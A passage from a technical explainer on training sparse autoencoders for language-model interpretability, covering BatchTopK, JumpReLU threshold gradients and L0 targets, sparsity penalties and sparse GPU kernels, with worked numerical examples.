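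With both changes, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two SAEs differed in language model, training length and method, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to TopK.

### BatchTopK on a small example

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) changed the selection step of TopK. The SAE pools the pre-activations of all B tokens in the batch and keeps the k × B largest. Tokens still have k active latents on average, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

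Take three tokens, six latents and k = 2. The encoder produces these pre-activations:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

TopK keeps the two largest values in each row. BatchTopK keeps the six largest of all 18 values, which are 2.1, 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7.

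| Token | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.1 and 1.6 | 2.1, 1.6 and 1.2 |
| C | 1.8 and 0.7 | 1.8 and 0.7 |

BatchTopK differs from TopK here only in dropping token A's 0.3 and keeping token B's 1.2. If the latents' directions are orthogonal and have length one, dropping a latent with value a adds a² to the reconstruction error. Dropping 0.3 adds 0.09 and keeping 1.2 avoids 1.44, so BatchTopK lowers the total error by 1.35 with the same number of active latents, six. In this idealised case, no other choice of six active latents across these three tokens gives a lower error.

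The code no longer fits a table with k columns, because token B needs three. The total number of entries is still known in advance, so a program can store the code as a list of k × B entries, each containing a token number, a latent number and a value. In the worked example, storing the token numbers would raise the size from 2 MiB to 3 MiB.

BatchTopK uses the same auxiliary loss as TopK. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) independently proposed nearly the same selection method under the name Mutual Choice. It also proposed Feature Choice, in which every latent is active at least once in every batch, so none can die. This requires each batch to have at least as many active entries as there are latents. The worked example has 262,144 active entries for 1,048,576 latents, so Feature Choice would need a batch four times as large.

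### The global threshold at inference

Pooling creates a problem when people use the trained SAE, because whether a latent counts as active on a token depends on unrelated tokens in the batch. If token A were alone in its batch, BatchTopK would keep both 0.9 and 0.3, but next to B and C it keeps only A's 0.9, so latent 2 is no longer active on A. This matters little in training, where each batch is a large random mixture of text, but in use a batch may hold a single passage, or just one token when the model is generating text.

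Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled selection with a fixed threshold once training is over. In each of a number of batches they find the smallest activation that survived the selection, and they average these minima:

θ = E[min{z_ij : z_ij > 0}]

Here z_ij is the value of latent j on token i, and the average runs over batches. In the small example the minimum is 0.7. At inference, the SAE keeps every pre-activation above θ and zeroes the rest. This rule is a JumpReLU with one threshold for the whole dictionary, whereas the JumpReLU SAEs in the next section learn a separate threshold for each latent.

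As with an L1 SAE, a program can then check a single latent without computing the others. But L0 at inference is only approximately k. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs as baselines and then measured their L0. It was 3–6% below the k they had set on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 3–9% above it on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors. They trained the CLIP SAEs on one collection of images and tested them on another, which may explain the excess.

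### Results on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU, training each SAE on a billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, they varied the dictionary size from 3,072 to 24,576 latents and k from 16 to 64. With k = 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and degraded the model's predictions less at most dictionary sizes. With 12,288 latents, it beat both TopK and JumpReLU on both measures at k = 16, 32 and 64.

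The results on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, were more mixed. BatchTopK again had the lowest reconstruction error at all three values of k. It also disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at k = 16, but more at 32 and 64. To get JumpReLU SAEs with roughly matching L0, Bussmann and colleagues had to find a sparsity coefficient for each one. The coefficients were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, so those for one model would have been wrong for the other.

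Stępień and colleagues used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and the same dictionary width, but different training text. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the measured L0 in brackets. SoftSAE is their own design, described below.

| k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% (20.0) | 83.1% (19.5) | 82.1% (18.0) |
| 40 | 85.7% (40.0) | 85.7% (38.3) | 84.6% (36.7) |
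| 80 | 88.2% (80.0) | 88.2% (75.6) | 87.4% (74.4) |
| 160 | 90.4% (160.0) | 90.4% (150.6) | 89.1% (152.7) |
| 320 | 92.7% (320.0) | 92.8% (302.3) | 92.0% (302.4) |

BatchTopK matches TopK with slightly fewer active latents. Doubling k adds about 2.5 percentage points, so at equal L0 BatchTopK would be ahead by only a few tenths of a point. On this evidence, BatchTopK improves reconstruction slightly, with almost no overhead.

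### Whether each token needs its own k

The argument for varying the number of latents is that some tokens contain more information than others. Gao and colleagues called a fixed k "likely suboptimal" and said they would rather constrain the average L0 than its value on every token. The BatchTopK SAE on GPT-2 small gives this view some support, since it used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with the fewest latents were the marker that opens each text, where a TopK SAE would still use k latents even though this is before the model has processed any text.

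BatchTopK responds to the size of pre-activations, though, which is only a rough guide to complexity. Stępień and colleagues object that several high values on one token may reflect redundant latents instead of separate concepts. A token also takes a larger share of the batch's budget when x − b_pre is longer, because doubling that vector's length doubles its dot products with the encoder directions. Gao and colleagues largely prevent this by rescaling every activation vector to length one before training.

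Yao and colleagues tried to measure complexity directly. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to score 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts, and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's activations. The probe's output then sets k for each input. On Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72. In one comparison, k ranged from 103 on simple texts to 394 on complex ones. Across ten models, they report better reconstruction than with a fixed k. But a text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as complex doesn't necessarily produce activations that take more directions to describe.

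SoftSAE learns k from the reconstruction task. A small second network takes x as input and outputs k̂, which lies between zero and a maximum that Stępień and colleagues set to twice the target average. Ordinary selection would block the gradient to k̂ because it either keeps or drops each latent. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. A penalty discourages the average k̂ from rising above the target.

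Soft weights let the SAE get around the sparsity limit by storing information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. SoftSAE therefore freezes the second network and switches to ordinary TopK, with k̂ rounded to a whole number, for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps on Gemma 2 2B. It uses the same hard selection at inference.

On images, the learned k̂ is sensibly low for a single bird against a plain sky and high for crowded scenes or pictures containing text. However, adapting k to the input didn't improve reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B, where SoftSAE explained 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points less variance than TopK at every k in the table. Its slightly lower L0 accounts for only part of the gap. SoftSAE did better on feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate where a more specific latent does. It had less absorption than either TopK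 or BatchTopK from k = 40 upwards.

SoftSAE also takes longer to train, at about 6 hours on Gemma 2 2B compared with 2.5 for the baselines. Stępień and colleagues say the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries, such as those with 65,536 latents. The second network has a hidden layer as wide as the dictionary, so in the worked example it would add another 4.3 billion weights and a second dense product as large as the encoder's. SoftSAE in its current form doesn't suit SAEs with millions of latents.

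*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces k with sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold τ from every score, sets negative results to zero and chooses τ so that the rest add up to one. In the small example, sparsemax keeps three latents for token A, two for B and one for C. This is almost the reverse of BatchTopK's allocation, because sparsemax depends on the gaps between the top scores and the others, and token A's scores are all close together.

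Sparsemax has the lowest reported reconstruction error of six designs on GPT-2 small, for example 0.005 compared with 0.014 for TopK at 3,072 latents. However, the baseline results are odd. TopK's error on the same text is 0.059 at 6,144 latents, 0.010 at 12,288 and 0.055 at 24,576, and widening the dictionary shouldn't make the error fluctuate like this. Sparsemax also doesn't let the researcher set L0 directly.

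### Overfitting to k and penalties before the selection

A TopK SAE also adapts to the k it was trained with. Gao and colleagues changed k after training and found that reconstruction kept improving as k rose slightly above its original value, then became much worse as k increased further. Makhzani and Frey had also seen the small gain, and used somewhat more than k units at test time. The decline makes sense because the loss never included the latents just below the cut-off, so training didn't make their values useful.

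One remedy is to train for several values of k at once. Gao and colleagues added one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k. The resulting SAE worked at every k they tried but was slightly worse at the original one. It also worked equally well with a fixed threshold, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs do worse if the threshold lets through more than k latents on average. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* sums the error over all sparsity levels up to k. The decoder adds the latents one at a time, so it already computes every intermediate reconstruction. The extra losses made a step only about 1% slower than an equally optimised TopK step.

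Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, returned to penalties, which TopK was meant to make unnecessary. They keep TopK and penalise the activations before the selection, in one of two ways:

- The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the activations that the selection is about to discard. It pushes a latent towards zero on inputs where it isn't among the top k, and it doesn't shrink the values that the decoder uses.
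- The ratio penalty divides the sum of an input's activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is small when a few latents hold most of the total, and it stays the same if all the activations grow or shrink together.

Both penalties apply only to latents selected for at least one input in the batch. In the small example, TopK never selects latent 6, so the penalties don't apply to it even though it has the value 1.2 on token B. If they did, they would lower its value with no reconstruction gradient to counteract them. Without this exemption, one SAE with 8,192 latents ended with 2,514 dead ones instead of 40.

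Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on three image models with k = 32, 64 and 128. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The off-support penalty raised the average score in every setting with almost no change in reconstruction. The score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 on a model trained to classify images, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 on Google's SigLIP2. The ratio penalty raised the score less but made the SAE more robust to a change of k. When they kept fewer latents than in training, the SAE trained with the ratio penalty lost less accuracy than plain TopK. When they kept more, the error stayed nearly flat with either penalty but rose with plain TopK.

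The penalties don't resolve the objection about complexity, because these SAEs still use up to k latents on every input. They also bring back a coefficient λ, which Jacquier and colleagues chose separately for each combination of model, dataset and k. This coefficient needs less careful tuning than the one in L1, because k limits L0 whatever λ is. Nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to language models or to dictionaries with millions of latents.

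Plain TopK remains in use despite these proposals, for example as the default in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026.

### What the selection costs

Finding the largest values takes little arithmetic, but the program must read every pre-activation from memory, often several times. The running time therefore grows with B × n and hardly depends on k.

In *Prof-K*, Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues (2026) measured how much time selecting the latents takes when training BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 XL with an Nvidia H100. With PyTorch's standard routine, selection took 18.5% of each step's time with 65,536 latents and a batch of 4,096. With 262,144 latents and a batch of 8,192, it took 25.1%, or about 66 of 264 milliseconds.

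The worked example has twice as many pre-activations as that largest run, so the same routine would take about 130 milliseconds. The encoder's forward product would take about 88 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations a second. If sparse kernels remove most of the other matrix products, selection could become the slowest part of the step.

Prof-K, their replacement, usually reads the full set of values only once. It draws a small random sample, uses it to estimate a threshold slightly below the true cut-off, and copies every value above the threshold into a small buffer. It then makes an exact selection from the buffer. If the buffer has too few values or overflows, Prof-K draws a new sample and repeats the pass, so the result is always exact. At the setting they used, a repeat is needed at most once in a thousand selections. Prof-K made whole training steps 1.20 to 1.30 times faster and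 left the training results unchanged.

It also needs only a few megabytes of working memory. *RadiK* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact method that is faster than PyTorch's on large inputs, but Dziarmaga and colleagues measured its workspace at about 8 bytes per value. That would be 32 GiB for the worked example, as much as the SAE's weights.

TopK's selection is easier to parallelize than BatchTopK's because each token's row is a separate small problem. *RTop-K* (2024) processes rows in parallel and uses binary search to find the threshold that leaves k values in each row. Makhzani and Frey had suggested much the same for parallel hardware in 2013. *RTop-K* reports an average speed-up of 7.29 times over earlier GPU methods with exact results, and 11.49 times if the search stops early and accepts a slightly wrong set. Its training tests used graph neural networks, so the gain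 for wide SAEs is uncertain. Both kinds of selection become harder when the latents are split across accelerators.

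## JumpReLU and learned thresholds

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold and learns the thresholds during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed it for SAEs as a simpler successor to gated SAEs, which several of them had designed earlier that year. With u for a latent's pre-activation and θ for its threshold, which must be positive, the function is

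JumpReLU_θ(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent. A ReLU SAE can set these false positives to zero by lowering the latent's bias, but this also lowers every genuine activation. With JumpReLU, raising the threshold θ sets them to zero and leaves the values above θ unchanged.

The training loss penalises L0 itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

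Here ‖z‖₀ is the token's L0, so each active latent adds λ to the loss, whatever its value. If a latent's direction doesn't overlap with any other and its pre-activation u is accurate, as in the earlier example, keeping the latent active lowers the reconstruction error by u² and adds λ to the loss, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.04 the threshold is 0.2, and latents that should have the values 2 and 0.5 keep them. The L1 penalty in the earlier example also zeroed everything up to 0.2, but it reduced those two latents to 1.8 and 0.3.

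### A gradient for the threshold

Ordinary gradients can't train θ for the same reason they can't minimise L0 directly. A tiny change in θ usually leaves the same latents active, so the loss doesn't change.

The average loss over all possible tokens does change smoothly, because a small fraction of tokens lies in any interval that θ crosses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient for latent i:

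∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | uᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ = 2θᵢ W_dec,i · (x − x̂)

pᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. Iᵢ is how much switching the latent on lowers the reconstruction error of a token exactly at the threshold, if x̂ counts the latent as half active. The bracket compares this reduction with the sparsity penalty λ. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when the reduction is larger than λ, so the latent becomes active more often, and raises the threshold when the reduction is smaller.

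Hardly any token lies exactly at the threshold, so the program uses tokens near it. For a batch of B tokens, the estimate is

(1/(Bε)) Σₜ (Iᵢ(xₜ) − λ) · K((uᵢ(xₜ) − θᵢ)/ε)

The kernel K is a function that sets how much each token counts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangular kernel, which is 1 for inputs between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise. The bandwidth ε is then the width of a window centred on the threshold, and only tokens inside the window contribute.

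In code, the estimate comes from a straight-through estimator, which keeps the true step function in the forward pass and substitutes an invented slope in the backward pass. JumpReLU needs two such substitutes, one for the activation and one for the step H(u − θ) that counts active latents in the penalty:

∂JumpReLU_θ(u)/∂θ → −(θ/ε) · K((u − θ)/ε)

∂H(u − θ)/∂θ → −(1/ε) · K((u − θ)/ε)

In this recipe, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do in a TopK SAE.

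Here is one update for a single latent, with θ = 0.50, λ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and a batch of four tokens. The window runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

| Pre-activation | Latent active | In window | W_dec,i · (x − x̂) | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no | no | | | |
| 0.47 | no | yes | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.52 | yes | yes | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| 0.90 | yes | no | | | |

The last column sums to −0.10. Dividing by Bε = 0.4 gives a gradient of −0.25, so a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises θ to 0.5025. The average benefit near the threshold is 0.15, less than the sparsity penalty of 0.2, so a slightly higher threshold is worthwhile. Real implementations train the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive, and use Adam.

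### Choosing the bandwidth

A wide window (large ε) biases the estimate because it includes tokens far from the threshold, where the latent's benefit differs from its benefit at θ, while a narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it averages over few tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that when ε was too large, the SAEs were suitably sparse but reconstructed less well than they could have. When it was too small, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs didn't become sparse. After sweeps over several layers and sites, they chose ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one. McDougall and colleagues (2025) and He and colleagues (2026) used the same value.

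In the worked example, encoder directions are random at the start of training, and pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A window 0.001 wide around the usual starting threshold of 0.001 contains a latent's pre-activation on about 2.5% of tokens, or roughly 100 in a batch of 4,096. Once L0 has fallen to 64, the average latent is active on one token in 16,384, or once every four batches. Its pre-activation probably falls inside the window even less often, so most thresholds get no gradient in most steps.

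Triangular and Gaussian kernels gave similar results, so the kernel's shape matters little. One of the developers reported in the discussion under the announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, that larger batches and momentum hadn't helped much either. They suspected that a single ε was too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but had no reliable way to adapt it during training. Thresholds can also fail to train when the optimizer's averages have low precision, as a later section explains.

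### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs of each design at several levels of sparsity on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They then spliced each SAE into the model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

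At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently damaged the model's predictions less than gated SAEs did. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. They also had few dead latents, without an auxiliary loss or resampling. In contrast, about 40% of the latents died in layer 20 gated SAEs trained with the original loss.

Latents from the three designs were about equally interpretable. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs and gave the three designs similar scores. In an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, Google's Gemini Flash explained each latent, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations. Average scores differed only slightly between designs, much less than scores varied within each design.

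Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", which seems fair. They tested one language model, and JumpReLU didn't consistently beat BatchTopK in the later comparisons described in the previous section.

### Whether JumpReLU is cheaper to train

"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" argues that JumpReLU SAEs are more efficient to train than TopK and gated SAEs. JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a threshold separately, so it avoids TopK's partial sort. Unlike a gated SAE, it needs only one forward and one backward pass per training step, with no auxiliary term in the loss.

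The argument against gated SAEs is sound, because they need 50% more compute per step. The argument against TopK depends on the software. A dense step in the worked example takes about 530 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations a second, and selection with PyTorch's standard routine would add about 130 milliseconds. JumpReLU's threshold comparison adds very little, because a program can make it while writing the pre-activations to memory. But the speed-ups that Dziarmaga and colleagues measured with Prof-K imply that Prof-K removes most of TopK's selection time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves trained their TopK SAEs with an approximate selection, which was much faster than exact selection and gave similar results. TopK's auxiliary loss still requires extra computation.

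JumpReLU saves the compute needed for top-k selection, but this saving is easy to lose because L0 again depends on a coefficient, λ. If the first λ gives the wrong L0, a second training run takes more compute than selection would have added to the first.

JumpReLU SAEs are far from sparse at first. With thresholds at 0.001 and random encoder directions, about 47% of latents start active, or roughly 500,000 in the worked example. λ rises from zero over the first 10,000 steps in Gemma Scope and the first 50,000 in Gemma Scope 2. As with L1, sparse kernels save little during this period.

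### From a coefficient to a target

Finding λ can be slow as well as repetitive. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's post from October 2025, reports that the original recipe looked broken for most of training. L0 hardly fell, and raising λ seemed to have no effect until about a billion tokens. In the worked example, a billion tokens take about a day and a half on one accelerator, so even a short trial of one λ takes more than a day.

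One likely reason is that the thresholds start very low and move slowly. On average, Adam moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 on log θ. At that rate, raising a threshold a hundredfold takes at least 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens at their batch size, even if every gradient points the same way.

They had already tried a penalty that removes the search for λ. With L* for the target L0, it is

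λ(‖z‖₀/L* − 1)²

On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, L0 ended close to each target and reconstructions were about as good as with the linear penalty. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a similar penalty with a different scale:

λ · (2/L*) · (‖z‖₀ − L*)²

They explain the factor 2/L* as making the gradient about as strong as the linear penalty's when L0 is twice the target. The printed formula doesn't do this. The linear penalty's derivative with respect to L0 is always λ, while the quadratic one's is

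4λ(‖z‖₀ − L*)/L*

At twice the target this is 4λ, and it equals λ when L0 is 25% above the target. A factor of 1/(2L*) would match the explanation exactly, so the 2 may belong in the denominator. Anyone who reuses a value of λ from the linear penalty should check which version the code contains. The factor has less effect on the final L0, because both versions have their minimum at L*.

Both target penalties, as printed, apply to the number of active latents on each token. If one token has 50 active latents and another has 150, their average meets a target of 100, but both tokens incur a penalty. This discourages the variation in count between tokens that JumpReLU otherwise allows. Applying the same formula to the batch average would still let the count vary between tokens.

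With a target L0, researchers no longer need a new λ for every SAE. He et al. kept λ at 1.0 for their whole Qwen3 collection. But a target doesn't guarantee L0 the way TopK does. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the first of the two target penalties and added random noise to the pre-activations. With a target of 256, L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels and overshot the target by 30% at another. TopK and BatchTopK kept their L0 throughout. Ordinary training doesn't add such noise, so this stress test gives little evidence of how far L0 normally drifts.

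*SynthSAEBench* (2026) keeps the linear penalty and adjusts λ automatically. After each batch, a controller raises λ by up to 0.03% if a running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it if L0 is below. It makes adjustments 100 times smaller when L0 is moving towards the target, to avoid overshooting. At the maximum rate, a tenfold change in λ takes about 7,700 steps. The controller works for L1 SAEs too, though *SynthSAEBench* used it on synthetic data with only 4,096 latents.

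Learned thresholds can also make training unstable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a training collapse in a related design to the moment the thresholds were unfrozen. In one group of runs, the loss began a sustained rise a median of eight steps later. The problem occurred only at one site, which had an unusually wide range of activations, and periodically resetting the thresholds of resampled dead latents suppressed it.

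### Latents that are active too often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both contain some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these are often hard to interpret. In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, such latents made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary. But 0.06% of 131,000 latents is about 79, and if each is active on 10% of tokens, together they add about 8 to the SAE's L0.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in March 2025 why an L0 penalty permits this. Average L0 is the sum of the latents' frequencies, where a latent's frequency fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active. One latent with a frequency of 50% therefore costs as much as 500 latents with a frequency of 0.1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

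λ Σᵢ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

With f₀ = 10%, the penalty is 1.1 times as large as before for a latent active on 1% of tokens, and six times as large for one active on half of all tokens. The straight-through estimator makes this penalty trainable because a latent's frequency is an average of the same step function that appears in L0. TopK has no sparsity penalty to modify in this way.

On an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse at a given L0. McDougall and colleagues combined a penalty on frequent latents with their L0 target. With an aggressive setting, this eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time.

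It isn't clear that this improves the dictionary. Smith and colleagues point out that training may just split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that most frequent latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The space they span stays much the same when training starts from a different random seed, although the individual latents change. This suggests that they represent real quantities that can be positive or negative, each of which needs two latents because activations can't be negative.

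### Anthropic's tanh penalty

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with the tanh penalty mentioned earlier:

λ Σᵢ tanh(4zᵢ‖W_dec,i‖)

For a decoder column of length one, the penalty is 0.38λ for an activation of 0.1, 0.96λ for an activation of 0.5 and almost exactly λ for an activation of 2. It therefore nearly counts active latents, but unlike L0 it has an ordinary gradient that pushes weak activations down. Anthropic's team also applies the straight-through gradient to all of the SAE's parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply it only to the thresholds.

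Anthropic also uses a wider window, with ε = 2. It scales activations to an average length of √d, so in the worked example ε = 0.001 on Google's scale would correspond to 0.064. Anthropic's window is therefore about 30 times as wide relative to the inputs. λ increases throughout training to a final value of around 20.

To prevent dead latents, the team chooses the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at the start. In the worked example this is 1% of the dictionary, compared with 47% under Google's initialization. The team also adds a small penalty on inactive latents:

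λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ)‖W_dec,i‖

An inactive latent has zᵢ = 0, so this formula lowers its threshold but gives its encoder direction no gradient. The team calls the term "pre-act loss", so they probably meant to use the pre-activation uᵢ. With uᵢ instead of zᵢ, the term would also train the encoder.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that this version solved the problems with the original recipe. L0 responded to λ as readily as in an L1 SAE, and training needed far fewer tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs also beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify text. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with the mathematics, since the tanh penalty acts on every weakly active latent and the original only on those inside a narrow window. The researcher still has to choose λ to get a particular L0.

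### Three ways to set a threshold

TopK and BatchTopK also amount to thresholds, as described in the previous section, so the three activation functions differ mainly in which latents and tokens share a threshold.

| Activation function | Threshold | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | One per token, just below its kth largest pre-activation | L0 on every token |
| BatchTopK in training | One per batch | Average L0 |
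| BatchTopK after training | One for all latents and tokens | Nothing further |
| JumpReLU | One per latent | λ or a target L0 |

In the example from the previous section, TopK with k = 2 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.25 for token A, 1.4 for token B and 0.65 for token C. BatchTopK uses 0.65 for all three. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, so it could keep latent 2's value of 0.3 on token A and drop latent 6's value of 0.6 on token C, which is impossible with a single threshold for all latents and tokens.

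*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve an optimisation problem that keeps the activations close to the pre-activations under a sparsity penalty or limit. BatchTopK limits each batch to kB active latents, and JumpReLU applies a penalty λ to each active latent. If latents don't interfere, λ = 0.4 gives a threshold of √0.4, or about 0.63, and selects the same six values as BatchTopK in the example. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents and lets the penalty per latent vary, while JumpReLU with a linear penalty does the reverse.

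Converting a trained BatchTopK SAE to a fixed threshold is now routine, and both *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) do it. The conversion changes a TopK SAE more, because its original threshold varied by token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that a TopK SAE with a fixed threshold matches the original's average L0 but not its L0 on each token.

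*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* also uses a rescaling that can turn separate thresholds into a shared one. Dividing each latent's pre-activation by its threshold θᵢ and multiplying its decoder column by θᵢ moves every threshold to 1 and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Separate thresholds therefore add flexibility only if the decoder columns have a fixed length, as they do in most recipes.

These equivalences hold for the forward pass. In the backward pass, TopK needs only the latents it selected, while JumpReLU also needs those just below their thresholds. In the numerical update above, leaving out the inactive token at 0.47 would change the gradient from −0.25 to −0.65, so θ would rise 2.6 times as much.

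This error doesn't average out over many batches. When an active latent reconstructs its part of the input perfectly, no reconstruction error remains along its direction, so I is zero and the token pushes the threshold up. Tokens just below the threshold provide most of the downward push, so a program that stored only active latents would tend to keep raising θ. A sparse implementation of the original recipe therefore has to record two variable-size sets of latents for each token, the active ones for the decoder and those inside the window for the threshold gradients.

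## Sparse kernels for the decoder and the gradients

A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator. The main program runs on an ordinary processor (the CPU) and launches kernels on the accelerator, specifying the data for each. Each launch starts many copies of the kernel, and each copy computes a small block of the output. The weighting function K used to train JumpReLU thresholds is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated.

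Standard kernels for matrix products are dense. They cut the matrices into tiles, load the tiles into fast on-chip memory and multiply every number in them. Multiplying by 0 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. Skipping a single multiplication would save no time, because the circuits work in step on a whole tile and one would sit idle until the others finished. In the worked example, 16,383 of every 16,384 entries in Z are zero, and a dense kernel multiplies by all of them.

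A sparse kernel saves this work because its input is a list of the nonzero entries. It has no zeros to check or skip.

### Two sparse operations

Gao and colleagues built their training code on two operations:

- **DenseSparseMatmul** multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one and does arithmetic only for the nonzero entries of the sparse matrix.
- **MatmulAtSparseIndices** takes two dense matrices and computes their product only at listed positions.

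These two operations, with a rearrangement for the pre-bias, replace the dense products in five of the six computations in a training step. The last column gives the number of operations in the worked example.

| Computation | Method | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | Ordinary dense product | 35 trillion |
| Decoder forward | DenseSparseMatmul with Z and W_dec | 2.1 billion |
| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices with G and W_dec | 2.1 billion |
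| Decoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul with G and Z | 2.1 billion |
| Encoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul with D and X − b_pre | 2.1 billion |
| Pre-bias gradient | Sum D over the batch, then multiply by W_enc | 8.6 billion |

A sparse product handles B × k active entries, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per coordinate of the activation vector. That makes 2Bkd operations, or 2 × 4,096 × 64 × 4,096 ≈ 2.1 billion. A dense product takes 2Bnd, which is n/k = 16,384 times as many.

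### The decoder's forward pass

The sparse decoder takes the compact table that TopK produces, which lists k latent indices and their values for each token. In the pseudocode below, row i of W holds the decoder direction of latent i. The two outer loops run in parallel, with one copy of the kernel for each pair of token and coordinate block.

```
for each token t:
    for each block c of output coordinates:
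        total = b_pre[c]
        for j = 1 to k:
            i = index[t, j]
            total = total + value[t, j] * W[i, c]
        output[t, c] = total
```

In the earlier example with three tokens and k = 2, TopK keeps latents 2 and 4 for token B, with activations 2.1 and 1.6. The inner loop therefore runs twice, and the output is 2.1 times direction 2, plus 1.6 times direction 4, plus b_pre. The kernel never reads the directions of the other four latents.

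The decoder's memory layout greatly affects speed. W_dec has d rows and n columns, and PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row, so neighbouring numbers in a latent's direction would be 4 MiB apart in the worked example. A GPU fetches memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, which means each fetch would bring in one useful four-byte number and at least seven unneeded ones.

Gao and colleagues therefore store the decoder transposed, which puts all 4,096 numbers of a direction in one contiguous 16 KiB block. The hardware can then coalesce many small reads into a few large ones. The encoder matrix doesn't need transposing because it already has one row per latent.

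### The gradients and their write conflicts

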